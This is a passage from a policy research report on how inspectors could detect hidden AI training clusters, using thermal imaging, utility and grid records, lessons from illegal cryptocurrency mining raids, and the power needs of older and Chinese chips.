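A government could shorten the search by leaving out farmland and mountains. If the places worth checking made up 2% of China, one satellite could cover them in 60 days of clear weather. More satellites are coming. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported in December that SatVu's third satellite had returned its first pictures. Another company, Hydrosat (2026), has announced a group of satellites that would cover large areas at high resolution every day. How small a site they can find will depend heavily on their pixel size. With 20-metre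 pixels, a 10 MW site should be visible on a clear night, but a 1 MW site would warm its pixel by only about half a degree.

Even with faster coverage, a searcher would still have a long list of warm machines, because a running chiller looks much the same on a hospital as on a data centre. Repeated images could shorten the list. An office needs much less cooling on a winter night than on a summer afternoon, while a training cluster gives off nearly as much heat in January as in July. Comparing images from different seasons and times of day would therefore rule out many ordinary buildings, though not cold stores, some factories or data centres that do other work. SatVu hopes eventually to photograph the same place up to 20 times a day, which would suit this kind of check well.

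Drones give far more detail over a far smaller area. Suppose a drone's thermal camera has 640 by 512 pixels, each covering 10 centimetres of ground. Even a household air conditioner would fill dozens of pixels, so the size of the heat source hardly matters. But each picture covers only 64 by 51 metres, so matching one HotSat image would take nearly 5,000 pictures. A drone can therefore show which cooling units are running at a suspected address, as infrared video did at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, but it can't realistically find the address in the first place.

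An aircraft can carry a thermal camera 1,000 pixels wide. If each pixel covers one metre of ground, the camera images a strip one kilometre across. At 200 km/h, the aircraft could survey a large city of 1,000 square kilometres in about five hours, which makes a thermal search of an industrial region practical in a country that permits the flights. The search would produce a list of buildings with working cooling equipment, which inspectors would have to narrow down by other means.

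Sensors on the ground can also measure the warm air. The Arizona State University team drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centres near Phoenix, the smallest 36 MW. The air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average than the air upwind, and the difference was detectable about 500 metres away. This fits the study near Tokyo, because the air can warm while the ground hardly does. If the effect is proportional to power, a 10 MW site would warm the air by perhaps 0.2 °C, which traffic or a patch of trees could hide. A survey car also has to get within a few streets of the building, and the team needed to know where the building was to tell upwind from downwind.

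The smallest heat source that thermal sensors can find therefore depends mainly on whether the searcher has an address. With one, a satellite with 3.5-metre resolution should be able to detect heat from a site of about 1 MW, if the night is clear and the site uses ordinary outdoor cooling that nobody has disguised. That figure comes from the illustrative calculation and has not been confirmed by any published test. A drone sent to the address could detect sites well below 0.1 MW. Without an address, Landsat would probably miss anything under 100 MW and might miss much larger sites. Nobody has shown what sharper satellites would find in a search of a whole country.

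### Heat released under water

All these estimates assume that the heat escapes into the air. Teague and colleagues considered a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, releasing 150 to 200 MW at a depth of about 35 metres. In most open coastal water, currents would dilute the heat enough to keep the surface warming below its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Calm, shallow water would dilute the heat less, and they calculate that the surface of a still lake could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect.

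Satellites have followed warm water from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km, but that plant is rated at about 5,900 MW and releases its heat at one point on the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images wouldn't help much with a seabed cluster, because accurate sea temperatures require two longer infrared wavelengths that its camera doesn't record. Teague and colleagues still think a hidden cluster is more likely to be on land, since large training runs need constant repairs by hand. They expect inspectors would be more likely to notice an underwater site from the ships that lay its cables and service it than from its heat.

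## The load size at which a cluster shows up in grid and utility records

An electricity meter, unlike a thermal image, shows how much power a customer uses, when, and under what name. Every cluster that buys power from a grid has a meter, so even the smallest leaves a record. The cluster's size determines how many organisations hold a record and whether anything in it stands out.

### From the building's transformer to the transmission line

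A cable can carry only so much current before it overheats, so larger customers need a higher voltage. For the three-phase supply that most businesses use:

*Power = √3 × voltage × current*

At 480 volts, which is common in American commercial buildings, 3,000 amps deliver about 2.5 MW. A local line at 12,500 volts delivers 8.7 MW with 400 amps, and a transmission line at 138,000 volts delivers 190 MW with 800 amps. Utilities use different cutoffs between these kinds of supply, so the sizes in the table are approximate.

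| Facility power | Usual connection | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 MW | Transformer beside the building | The local utility's billing department |
| 2–10 MW | Distribution feeder, a medium-voltage line that also supplies the neighbours | Also the utility's planners, who check that the feeder can carry the load |
| 10–50 MW | Several feeders, or a substation for that customer alone | Also the transmission company |
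| Above 50 MW | Transmission line | Also the regional grid operator and often a regulator |

A 1 MW cluster may fit within the existing supply of a factory or office block, in which case its owner needs no new connection and the only trace is a larger bill. From about 10 MW, the utility usually has to build something, so it learns of the load months or years before the chips arrive. For example, nobody could have added the 150 MW substation at Colossus 1 without the utility's planners knowing.

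### The sizes at which the law requires a record

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Since 2024, its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive has required owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their location, floor area, installed power and yearly electricity use to a European database. The public sees only totals, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. At 1.5 kilowatts of IT power each, about 333 H100s reach the threshold. A 90-day run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs 325 H100s, which is just below it.

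Someone hiding a cluster would not report it, but honest reports from everyone else would still shorten the search. A utility could compare the database with its meter records and ask about any large, steady customer that was missing.

Texas sets its threshold at 75 MW. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, has used that figure since May 2025, and state law has included it since June 2025, according to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation from the utility CenterPoint Energy. The threshold covers factories as well as data centres. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT will study projects of this size in batches instead of one at a time under a new state framework. In September 2026 the state's utility commission adopted connection rules softer than its March draft (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). The final rules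 drop a non-refundable fee and give projects more time to start drawing power.

In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy proposed a federal threshold of 20 MW in a request to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), but it never became law. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their connection procedures, and its orders defined a large load as at least 50 MW, connected above 69,000 volts. National Law Review's *FERC Issues Show Cause Order on Large Load Interconnection Reforms* (2026) notes that some commenters had wanted a threshold as high as 250 MW, and that each operator may still propose its own definition. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders leave out Texas and much of the Southeast and West, and don't by themselves change any operator's terms.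 Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026) reports that five of the operators submitted reforms in November.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes technical standards for the grid, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. In April 2026 NERC proposed to register computing sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60,000 volts or more. In August it raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100,000 volts. Brinckman gives the figures behind that choice. American data centres had about 41,800 MW of active load and should have 79,500 MW by the end of 2027. The new thresholds would cover 86% of that, and a threshold of 75 MW would cover 80%.

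That is good coverage for a rule meant to prevent blackouts, but it is weak for finding hidden clusters, because the 14% it misses comes to 11,300 MW, enough to run more than five million H100s.

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit its standards and registration criteria. The draft still included the 50 MW threshold in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Brinckman expects approval in early 2027.

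| Rule | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Largest 90-day run just below it, on H100s in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | 0.5 MW of IT power | In force | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Original US federal proposal | 20 MW | Not adopted | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| FERC's orders to grid operators | 50 MW | Operators' reforms proposed | 7–9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| NERC registration | 50 MW | Awaiting FERC's approval | 7–9 × 10^25 FLOP |
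| Texas large-load rules | 75 MW | In force | 1.1–1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

A site just under 50 MW using B200s and 8-bit arithmetic could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time. All the American thresholds are therefore far too high to enforce a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, though they would work for a ban at 10^27 FLOP.

Less is public about China. Its planning commission's 2023 rules required an energy review for new projects that would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of 0.57 MW. Two state companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply most of the country, so the Chinese government can probably assemble better records than American officials, who deal with thousands of separate utilities. A foreign inspector would get these records only if the government handed them over.

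### What utilities know about a large computing site

Utilities have only recently started to ask what large computing customers do with their power. In May 2026, NERC sent them an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, after finding that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. It recommends that grid planners find out each site's minimum and maximum demand by season, how fast that demand can change, how it is split between computing and cooling, and what generators are on site. It also recommends that they ask what the site is for, with AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate answers, and that converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training trigger a new review.

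This information would be very useful to an inspector. The split between computing and cooling power gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which an outsider would otherwise have to guess. But the alert carries no penalties, and the customer supplies most of the answers. A dishonest owner could describe a training cluster as ordinary data storage, and the utility could check that claim only against the behaviour of the load.

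### Steady by the hour, uneven by the second

Offices and shops use much more power during the day than at night. A training cluster runs around the clock, so its hourly meter readings stay nearly flat for weeks. Power use for inference is less steady if most of the customers are in one part of the world, because they sleep at about the same time.

A training cluster's power demand can vary a lot within seconds. The chips calculate together, then exchange results, and many sit partly idle until the exchange finishes. Thousands of chips pause at the same moment, so the whole site's demand falls and then recovers. Saving a copy of the model or restarting after a fault can cause a bigger drop.

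In their 2024 description of how they trained Llama 3, Meta's engineers wrote that such pauses could change a data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly. The 16,384 H100s in that run needed about 25 MW of IT power, so a change that large would involve most of the cluster at once. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations" within seconds at computing sites, too fast for grid operators to respond, but doesn't specify how many came from AI training.

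The largest measured changes happen when a fault on a power line makes the voltage dip and data centres protect their equipment by switching to batteries or generators, which removes their demand from the grid. On 22 July 2026 this removed 3,800 MW in Northern Virginia, the largest such event in the history of the regional grid operator, PJM, as Howland reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). A similar event in Virginia in July 2024 removed about 1,500 MW, and FERC notes that NERC has documented several disturbances that computing sites caused or contributed to. Operators clearly notice changes this large, but these events are little evidence of whether they would notice a small site, and the same protective equipment is standard in data centres that have no AI chips.

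### What grid sensors can pick up

An ordinary billing meter reports every 15 to 60 minutes, which shows whether a load is steady from one interval to the next but hides swings within an interval. If a cluster alternates between 10 MW and 7 MW every few seconds, with equal time at each, its hourly reading is a steady 8.5 MW. Control rooms receive measurements from substations every few seconds, and the fastest sensors on the transmission network report 30 or more times a second. NERC wants transmission companies to install recorders at computing sites too, which would run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during a disturbance. These recorders would help classify sites the utility already knows about.

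When a cluster on a shared feeder changes its power demand, it also slightly changes the voltage for everyone nearby. The voltage change at the local substation is at most about the power swing divided by the substation's short-circuit strength, which is the power that would flow if its wires were joined together. If that strength is 200 MW and the cluster's demand swings by 30%, a 10 MW cluster could shift the voltage by up to 1.5%, a 1 MW cluster by up to 0.15% and a 0.1 MW cluster by up to 0.015%.

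A good sensor could easily measure the first of these shifts and might barely detect the second, but lifts, pumps and welding machines cause changes of that size all day. Training might still be distinguishable because the same power swing repeats every few seconds for weeks, and software can pick a regular signal out of random noise. Nobody has published a test of this on a distribution network.

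Sensors far from the site are almost useless for detecting a small cluster. An imbalance between supply and demand changes the frequency of the whole grid, which anyone can measure at a wall socket without the utility's help. The 1,500 MW loss of load in 2024 raised the frequency across the eastern United States by about 0.05 hertz. At that ratio, switching off a 10 MW cluster would raise it by about 0.0003 hertz, far less than it normally varies within a minute.

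Power swings during training may also get smaller. Nvidia has put energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks to smooth them, which protects the grid but removes some of the evidence. Inspectors can still treat strong swings as a sign of training, but a smooth load doesn't rule training out or necessarily mean that the operator is hiding something.

### How many customers look alike

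In 2023, Pilz and Heim put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten still rely on these figures, but note that the count of larger sites missed some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The growth in American demand since 2023 suggests that the number above 10 MW is now considerably higher, but there doesn't seem to be a newer worldwide count.

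Koopmanschap and Barten infer a total of between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW. The lower bound should be 335, because the number above 10 MW could be that low. If the count rises by the same factor with each tenfold drop in size, there were about 3,400 data centres above 1 MW in 2023.

Other customers with steady loads outnumber data centres. At 10 MW they include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and large hospital or university campuses. At 1 MW they include smaller hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, supermarkets and telephone exchanges.

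Total electricity consumption limits how many customers can have a load of a given size. American businesses and factories together draw about 280,000 MW on average, so there can't be more than 28,000 customers with a steady load of 10 MW, 280,000 with 1 MW, or 2.8 million with 0.1 MW. The real numbers must be much lower, because each limit assumes that customers of that size use all the power. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 0.1 MW load would blend in with millions of American businesses. That number is too high if they mean businesses with a steady 0.1 MW load, since two million of them would use more than 70% of the total. But even 100,000 such businesses would be far too many to visit.

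A utility can shorten the list because it knows each customer's name and often its trade, which a load curve doesn't show. A hospital's demand, for example, needs no further explanation. If the utility can add floor areas from property records, a cluster in its own building stands out by its power use per square metre. A 10 MW site in 3,000 square metres uses about 3,300 watts per square metre, while an American hospital averages around 35. A 0.1 MW cluster in a 12-metre container also uses over 3,000, so this measure works for small sites too.

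A cluster is harder to detect in these records when it shares a building or a meter with other loads. A 1 MW cluster in a warehouse of 20,000 square metres adds only 50 watts per square metre, and at a factory that already uses 20 MW it adds 5% to demand. A sudden, permanent rise in night-time demand might still reveal the cluster, though a new production line or a night shift would cause the same rise.

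### The floor at four sizes

These ratings assume that the utility shares everything it has and that the site buys all its power from the grid.

| Facility power | What the records can do | What could still hide a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | Identify the site individually, usually before it opens | A false account of what the computers do |
| 10 MW | List every customer of this size, so inspectors can check the unexplained ones | A meter shared with a large factory or campus |
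| 1 MW | Produce a shortlist if the utility also has trades and floor areas | A large building or an existing industrial supply |
| 0.1 MW | Check a tip about a known address | The number of similar customers |

About 10 MW is therefore a reasonable detection floor for a site with its own meter. Koopmanschap and Barten rate electricity records as only partly effective at this size, because the size of a load alone can't identify an AI site. But a utility can also look up the customer's name and send someone to the address. With a few thousand candidates, a government could afford these checks. At 1 MW the search might still work in a country with good property records, but no published trial shows how many clusters it would miss.

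A 90-day run at MIRI's limit needs 0.6 to 0.7 MW on H100s, which falls in the range where utility records are least tested.

### Uncooperative utilities and power made on site

This method cannot establish a minimum detectable cluster size unless the utility or state cooperates. A government hiding a cluster can withhold or alter the meter readings. Outsiders could then rely only on what they can observe, such as a new substation or transmission line, and a 1 MW site may need neither. Utility records are most useful to a government searching its own territory, or to inspectors whose treaty gives them access to the raw data and lets them check it against their own meters.

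Utility records also omit electricity that a site generates and uses itself, such as the output of Colossus 2's gas turbines. NERC's proposed definition covers only sites connected to the main grid, so it would exclude an off-grid site of any size. Self-supply is also becoming less suspicious, because American policy may make it normal for data centres to bring their own power.

Generators leave records with other organisations. A 10 MW gas plant burns around 65,000 cubic metres of gas a day, the combined use of more than 10,000 American homes, and a pipeline company has to meter and bill it. Large turbines usually need an air permit as well. An inspector who suspects that a cluster generates its own power should therefore ask for fuel and permit records, but a state that withholds its electricity data is unlikely to hand those over either.

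## What the search for illegal cryptocurrency mines shows

Nobody has published a trial search for hidden AI clusters, but police and utilities have spent years looking for illegal cryptocurrency mines. A bitcoin mine is a group of computers that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and its owner earns new coins when a guess is correct. Like an AI cluster's chips, its chips run day and night and turn their electricity into heat. Many owners hide their mines because they steal power or because their country bans mining.

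A mine's speed is the number of guesses it makes per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) lists an old machine that draws 1.4 kilowatts and two newer ones that draw 3.3 and 5.3 kilowatts. By its figures, 1 EH/s takes about 98 MW on the old machines and 21 to 26 MW on the newer ones.

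### China after the 2021 ban

China had three-quarters of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019. The government banned mining in mid-2021, and *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's declared mining had dropped to effectively zero by August. Rauchs worked on a Cambridge University index that estimates each country's share of mining from miners' internet addresses. Mining pools, whose members combine their machines and divide the coins, provide the addresses.

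The index showed China's share of world mining at zero for only two months, then at 22% in September 2021 and 21% in January 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) explains that miners could hardly have found or built so many secret sites in a month. Many had probably never stopped mining and had made their machines appear to be in other countries.

The index's numbers support this explanation. From August to September, the mining attributed to China rose by 30 EH/s, but the world total rose by only about 16. Unless machines elsewhere shut down or moved back to China, about 14 EH/s must already have been running there in August but attributed to other countries. The index attributed 9% of world mining in August, about 11 EH/s, to Ireland and Germany together, although the Cambridge team knew of almost no mines in either country.

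The ban did close many mines. World mining speed fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown. That fall is better evidence than the addresses, because anyone can work out the world total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles.

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that China still has 12.2% of world mining, or about 115 EH/s, five years after the 2021 ban. Mining at that rate on the newer machines takes 2,400 to 3,000 MW, nearly as much power as the 3 million H100e missing from Plan A's inventory would need. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* cites another firm's late-2025 estimate that China's share was 15% to 20%.

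But the Chinese government may know about much of this mining. Reuters describes both companies and individuals mining in provinces with surplus electricity and too many data centres, and a miner in Xinjiang said that new projects were under construction. The 115 EH/s measures all the banned mining that has not been shut down, and an unknown part of it has gone undetected.

Raids haven't made an obvious difference either. ForkLog reports that China's hashrate fell from 125 to 120 EH/s in early 2026, and that experts linked the fall to raids in Xinjiang the previous December. But China's share of world mining rose slightly over the same period, so the low profits that were shutting down machines everywhere could explain the whole fall.

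### Malaysia's raids

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Malaysia if miners pay their electricity bills and taxes. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reported that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises where miners stole power between 2020 and August 2025. The thefts cost the utility 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion).

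The utility uses smart meters and a database of suspects. According to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), police also fly drones over shops and abandoned houses to look for unexpected heat, and carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents complained of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings meant to cover the sound of the machines.

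The mines that police find are small. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives a figure of 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, an average of about 25 per raid. At 1.4 to 3.3 kilowatts each, 25 machines draw 34 to 82 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without registration, draw about 30 kilowatts.

The losses also suggest roughly how long the mines ran. The utility lost an average of about 330,000 ringgit at each of the 13,827 premises, the price of about 660,000 kilowatt-hours at 0.50 ringgit each, which is roughly the commercial rate. Twenty-five 3.3-kilowatt machines would take 11 months to use that much electricity, and 25 of the older machines would take more than two years.

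The table applies the same method to individual cases. The running time for the mine in Johor comes from Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The other times are estimates based on the value of the stolen power, given in The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) and the Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million* (2022).

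| Raid | Machines | Power | Time before the raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, July 2026, four rented premises | 71 | 0.1–0.2 MW | About a month |
| Perak Tengah, July 2026, two operations | 62 | 0.1–0.2 MW | One to two months |
| Kajang, October 2022, five vacant premises | 349 | 0.5–1.1 MW | Three to seven months |
| Average raid, 2022 to May 2026 | 25 | 0.03–0.08 MW | 11 months to over two years |

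These times come from mines that somebody found, so they leave out any that shut down or moved without being caught. By Philpot's count, Malaysia still has about 6 EH/s of mining. That would take nearly 50,000 of the 3.3-kilowatt machines, though some must belong to legal mines.

### Britain, Iran and Venezuela

In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm. They had heard about visitors at all hours, seen wiring and ventilation ducts, and flown a drone that detected a lot of heat. Inside they found about 100 machines mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. The machines would have drawn 0.1 to 0.3 MW. The drone did not reveal what was producing the heat, and police used it only to check a tip about an address they already had.

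Iran licenses some mines, but President Hassan Rouhani said in 2021 that about 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed. In 2024 the state electricity company offered a reward for reporting illegal machines, presumably because it couldn't find enough of them from its own records. Philpot reports that Iranian mining fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes disrupted the grid in February 2026. Unreliable power seems to have stopped more machines in Iran than inspectors had.

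Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its mining grew by about 20% in one quarter, to 6 EH/s, which takes 125 to 155 MW on newer machines. According to a researcher whom Philpot quotes, the state runs most of this mining. The police pursue private miners who draw on the residential grid, while the state mines with power that the grid can't otherwise use. For anyone worried about a government breaking its own treaty, this case is more relevant than the thousands of raids in Malaysia.

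### Counting legal mines in the United States

Even mines that operate openly can be hard to count. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 sites, which the agency found through trade publications, company accounts, news stories, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. The agency knew the capacity of only 101 of them, which total 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average.

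The agency had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites. For the other 49 sites with a known capacity, it evidently had no location precise enough to map. Some of these sites may have been very large.

The agency gives three reasons for the gaps. Mines range from a single computer to a huge data centre, so the small ones are hard to find among millions of electricity customers. Owners move their machines in search of cheaper power. Even when the agency finds a mine, it often can't learn how much power the mine uses. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* adds that small sites often don't need local permits and that private contracts with utilities can conceal how much power large sites use.

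A second estimate based on the Cambridge index put American bitcoin mining at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year, an average load of 2,900 to 10,400 MW. The known sites would use about 8,200 MW if they ran at 80% of capacity, as the agency assumed. The list could therefore be nearly complete or missing more than 2,000 MW.

The agency also found that output and the share of electricity used on site both rose sharply from 2021 at five small power plants where miners had moved in. Power plant records can therefore reveal a computing load that never reaches the public grid, at least where plant owners have to report.

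In January 2024 the agency got emergency approval for a compulsory monthly survey of miners. Mining companies took legal action, and the agency withdrew the survey on 1 March. By April 2026 it hadn't tried again, though it had started three voluntary pilot studies of data centres. Its difficulty in getting data was partly legal, since utilities already had meter readings for every mine connected to their grids.

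### What gave the mines away

| Clue | How it exposed mines | Whether an AI cluster would give the same clue |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid power | Malaysia's utility traced thefts to 13,827 premises | No, if the owner pays |
| Overloaded transformers | Stolen power can damage equipment sized for ordinary customers | Only if the owner hasn't asked for a big enough connection |
| Noise | Neighbours complained | Often, though liquid cooling needs fewer fans indoors |
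| Heat | Drones found warm buildings in Malaysia and England | Yes, but so would many other buildings |
| Informers and onlookers | Iran offered rewards, and a video exposed a mine in a Malaysian shopping mall | Yes, unless staff are loyal or afraid |
| Equipment sales | A manufacturer's sales in China recovered after the ban | Yes, and the chips are much more expensive |

Malaysia's totals don't separate these clues, so outsiders can't tell how many mines each one exposed. Theft is probably the most important clue. A utility can compare the power passing through a transformer with the total that customers on that transformer pay for. A large difference means someone on that line is stealing power, which narrows the search to a few streets before anyone flies a drone.

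The sales figures show that hidden mining exists, but not where it is. Canaan, a leading maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022, just after the crackdown, and 30.3% in 2024. Reuters' source put the share above 50% in the second quarter of 2025. China allows companies to make and sell the machines, so Canaan had no reason to conceal the sales.

### The sizes that went unnoticed

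In Malaysia, miners who stole electricity and used 30 to 80 kilowatts typically seem to have run for around a year before they were caught. A larger Bitcoin mine opened in a nearly empty mall on the Strait of Malacca in early 2022 and was gone by early 2025, after a TikTok video of it went viral. The mall's owners presumably knew about the mine, so the case shows only how long a mine can escape public attention.

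The totals for China, 2,400 to 3,000 MW, could come from 240 to 300 sites of 10 MW or from more than 30,000 sites the size of an average Malaysian mine. The Cambridge team thought that underground miners relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity, but Reuters' account of corporate miners and surplus data centres suggests that some sites are now much bigger. There are no public figures on how many sites above 10 MW the Chinese authorities have failed to notice.

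### How well the comparison fits AI

Suppose a hidden AI cluster faced the same risk of discovery as a Malaysian mine, with an average of 11 months before a raid and an equal risk every day. Forty H100s, which draw about 80 kilowatts, would need two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, and the chance of finding them before they finished would be 89%. A cluster of 325 H100s would finish in 90 days, which would reduce the chance to 24% unless its greater size made it easier to find.

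Both figures are probably too high for an owner who pays the electricity bill, because the utility would lose its best clue, the theft. A mine raided after a month has also already made money for its owner. The one in Johor had earned about S$25,000 to S$32,000 by then, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). But an AI cluster raided after a month has only a partly trained model, so inspectors who arrive before the run ends prevent most of the violation.

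In other ways, AI clusters should be easier to find. Mining machines work separately over an ordinary internet connection, so an owner can scatter them among empty shops and move them within days. The Johor mine needed only a manager and two technicians. Training normally needs fast links between chips, which make a cluster harder to move. It also normally needs people with rare skills, so investigators have fewer people to watch.

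AI chips also cost far more than mining machines. The machines seized in Kajang were worth roughly $1,200 each, so 25 of them would cost about $30,000, while 40 H100s would cost about $1.2 million. Having few manufacturers helps make chips traceable only if somebody records each sale and then tracks the chips. Three companies make over 85% of bitcoin-mining machines, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, but governments still don't know where the machines are.

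Outsiders can also track the total amount of Bitcoin mining, which they can't do for AI training. Miners have to report their results to a public network to get paid, which is how researchers saw that mining had returned to China. A cluster training a model in secret doesn't have to send anything to anyone, so if forbidden training resumed after a treaty, it might not appear in any index.

The biggest difference may be government cooperation. In Malaysia, the police, the utility and the ministries all wanted to find the mines and could enter the buildings. A foreign inspector looking for a state's own AI cluster would have none of that help. The inspector would also need a much higher success rate, because a treaty can fail over one missed cluster, whereas a utility saves a lot of money even if it finds only half of all illegal mines.

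## How much larger a cluster of older or Chinese chips must be

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, so a Chinese project building a hidden cluster may have to use older Nvidia chips or Chinese ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. If each chip is slower, a training run needs more of them, and the extra racks take up more floor space. If the chips also use more energy per operation, the site needs more electricity and cooling.

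The energy gap comes mostly from manufacturing. Smaller transistors generally use less energy per operation, and export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Epoch AI estimates that the best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits twice as many.

### Training work per joule

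The table compares six chips in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, and the equivalent servers draw up to 6.5 kW with A100s and 3.5 kW with V100s. The B200 and Ascend 910C figures are estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, published in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. For the Ascend 950DT, the newest of the six, Huawei gives about 100 kW per cabinet of 64 chips. SemiAnalysis's estimates include the network between servers, and the other rows include Epoch AI's usual allowance of an extra 14% for it.

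| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | IT power per chip | Billion FLOP per joule of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.50 kW | 100 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 0.93 kW | 135 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1.45 kW | 272 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 2.01 kW | 497 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 780 | 1.46 kW | 214 |
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | 486 | 1.78 kW | 109 |

The A100 does half as much work per joule as the H100, and the 910C falls between them. The 950DT does less work per joule than the A100, and in 16-bit arithmetic it is also slower than the 910C, its predecessor. Huawei shrank the two computing dies inside each chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, according to Epoch AI. The 950DT makes up for this by supporting 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C lacks, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap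 examined* shows. In 8-bit, it does about 206 billion FLOP per joule.

The 950DT's power figure is the least certain in the table. Huawei's 100 kW is a round number and may be the capacity of the cabinet's power supply rather than the chips' normal draw. Huawei's eight-chip air-cooled server draws even more per chip, up to 1.8 kW before counting any network. But Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists a card with a slower version of the 950 that draws less than 600 watts. If its overheads matched those of an Nvidia rack, that card would do about 50% more work per joule than the table gives for the 950DT.

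### One run of 10^26 FLOP

The next table shows how much equipment a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation would need with each chip. It assumes a PUE of 1.3, the average in Epoch AI's catalogue, and 2.3 square metres of hall per rack, as before. The V100, A100 and H100 rows assume cabinets filled to about 40 kW. The Huawei rows include cabinets for network switches, which the Nvidia rows leave out.

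| Chip and number format | Chips | Facility power | Racks | Hall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 257,000 | 167 MW | 2,700 | 6,200 m² |
| A100, 16-bit | 103,000 | 124 MW | 2,100 | 5,000 m² |
| H100, 16-bit | 32,500 | 61 MW | 1,000 | 2,400 m² |
| B200, 16-bit | 12,900 | 34 MW | 180 | 400 m² |
| B200, 8-bit | 6,400 | 17 MW | 90 | 200 m² |
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 41,200 | 78 MW | 1,700 | 4,000 m² |
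| Ascend 950DT, 16-bit | 66,200 | 153 MW | 1,300 | 3,000 m² |
| Ascend 950DT, 8-bit | 35,000 | 81 MW | 680 | 1,600 m² |

For the same computation, the A100 needs twice the H100's power, and the 910C needs 2.3 times the B200's. The V100, A100 and 910C also don't support the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that most frontier runs probably use, so a developer using 8-bit on B200s can do in 17 MW what takes 78 MW on 910Cs. The 950DT does support 8-bit but would still need 81 MW, though the figures for the smaller card suggest that 54 MW might be enough.

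The hall areas are rough estimates. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* gives about 1,000 square metres for 160 of Huawei's cabinets, nearly three times the area per rack assumed here. At that spacing, a 950DT cluster would need 8,100 square metres for 16-bit training or 4,300 for 8-bit. Even the larger figure is less than a fifth of the floor area of one building at Abilene.

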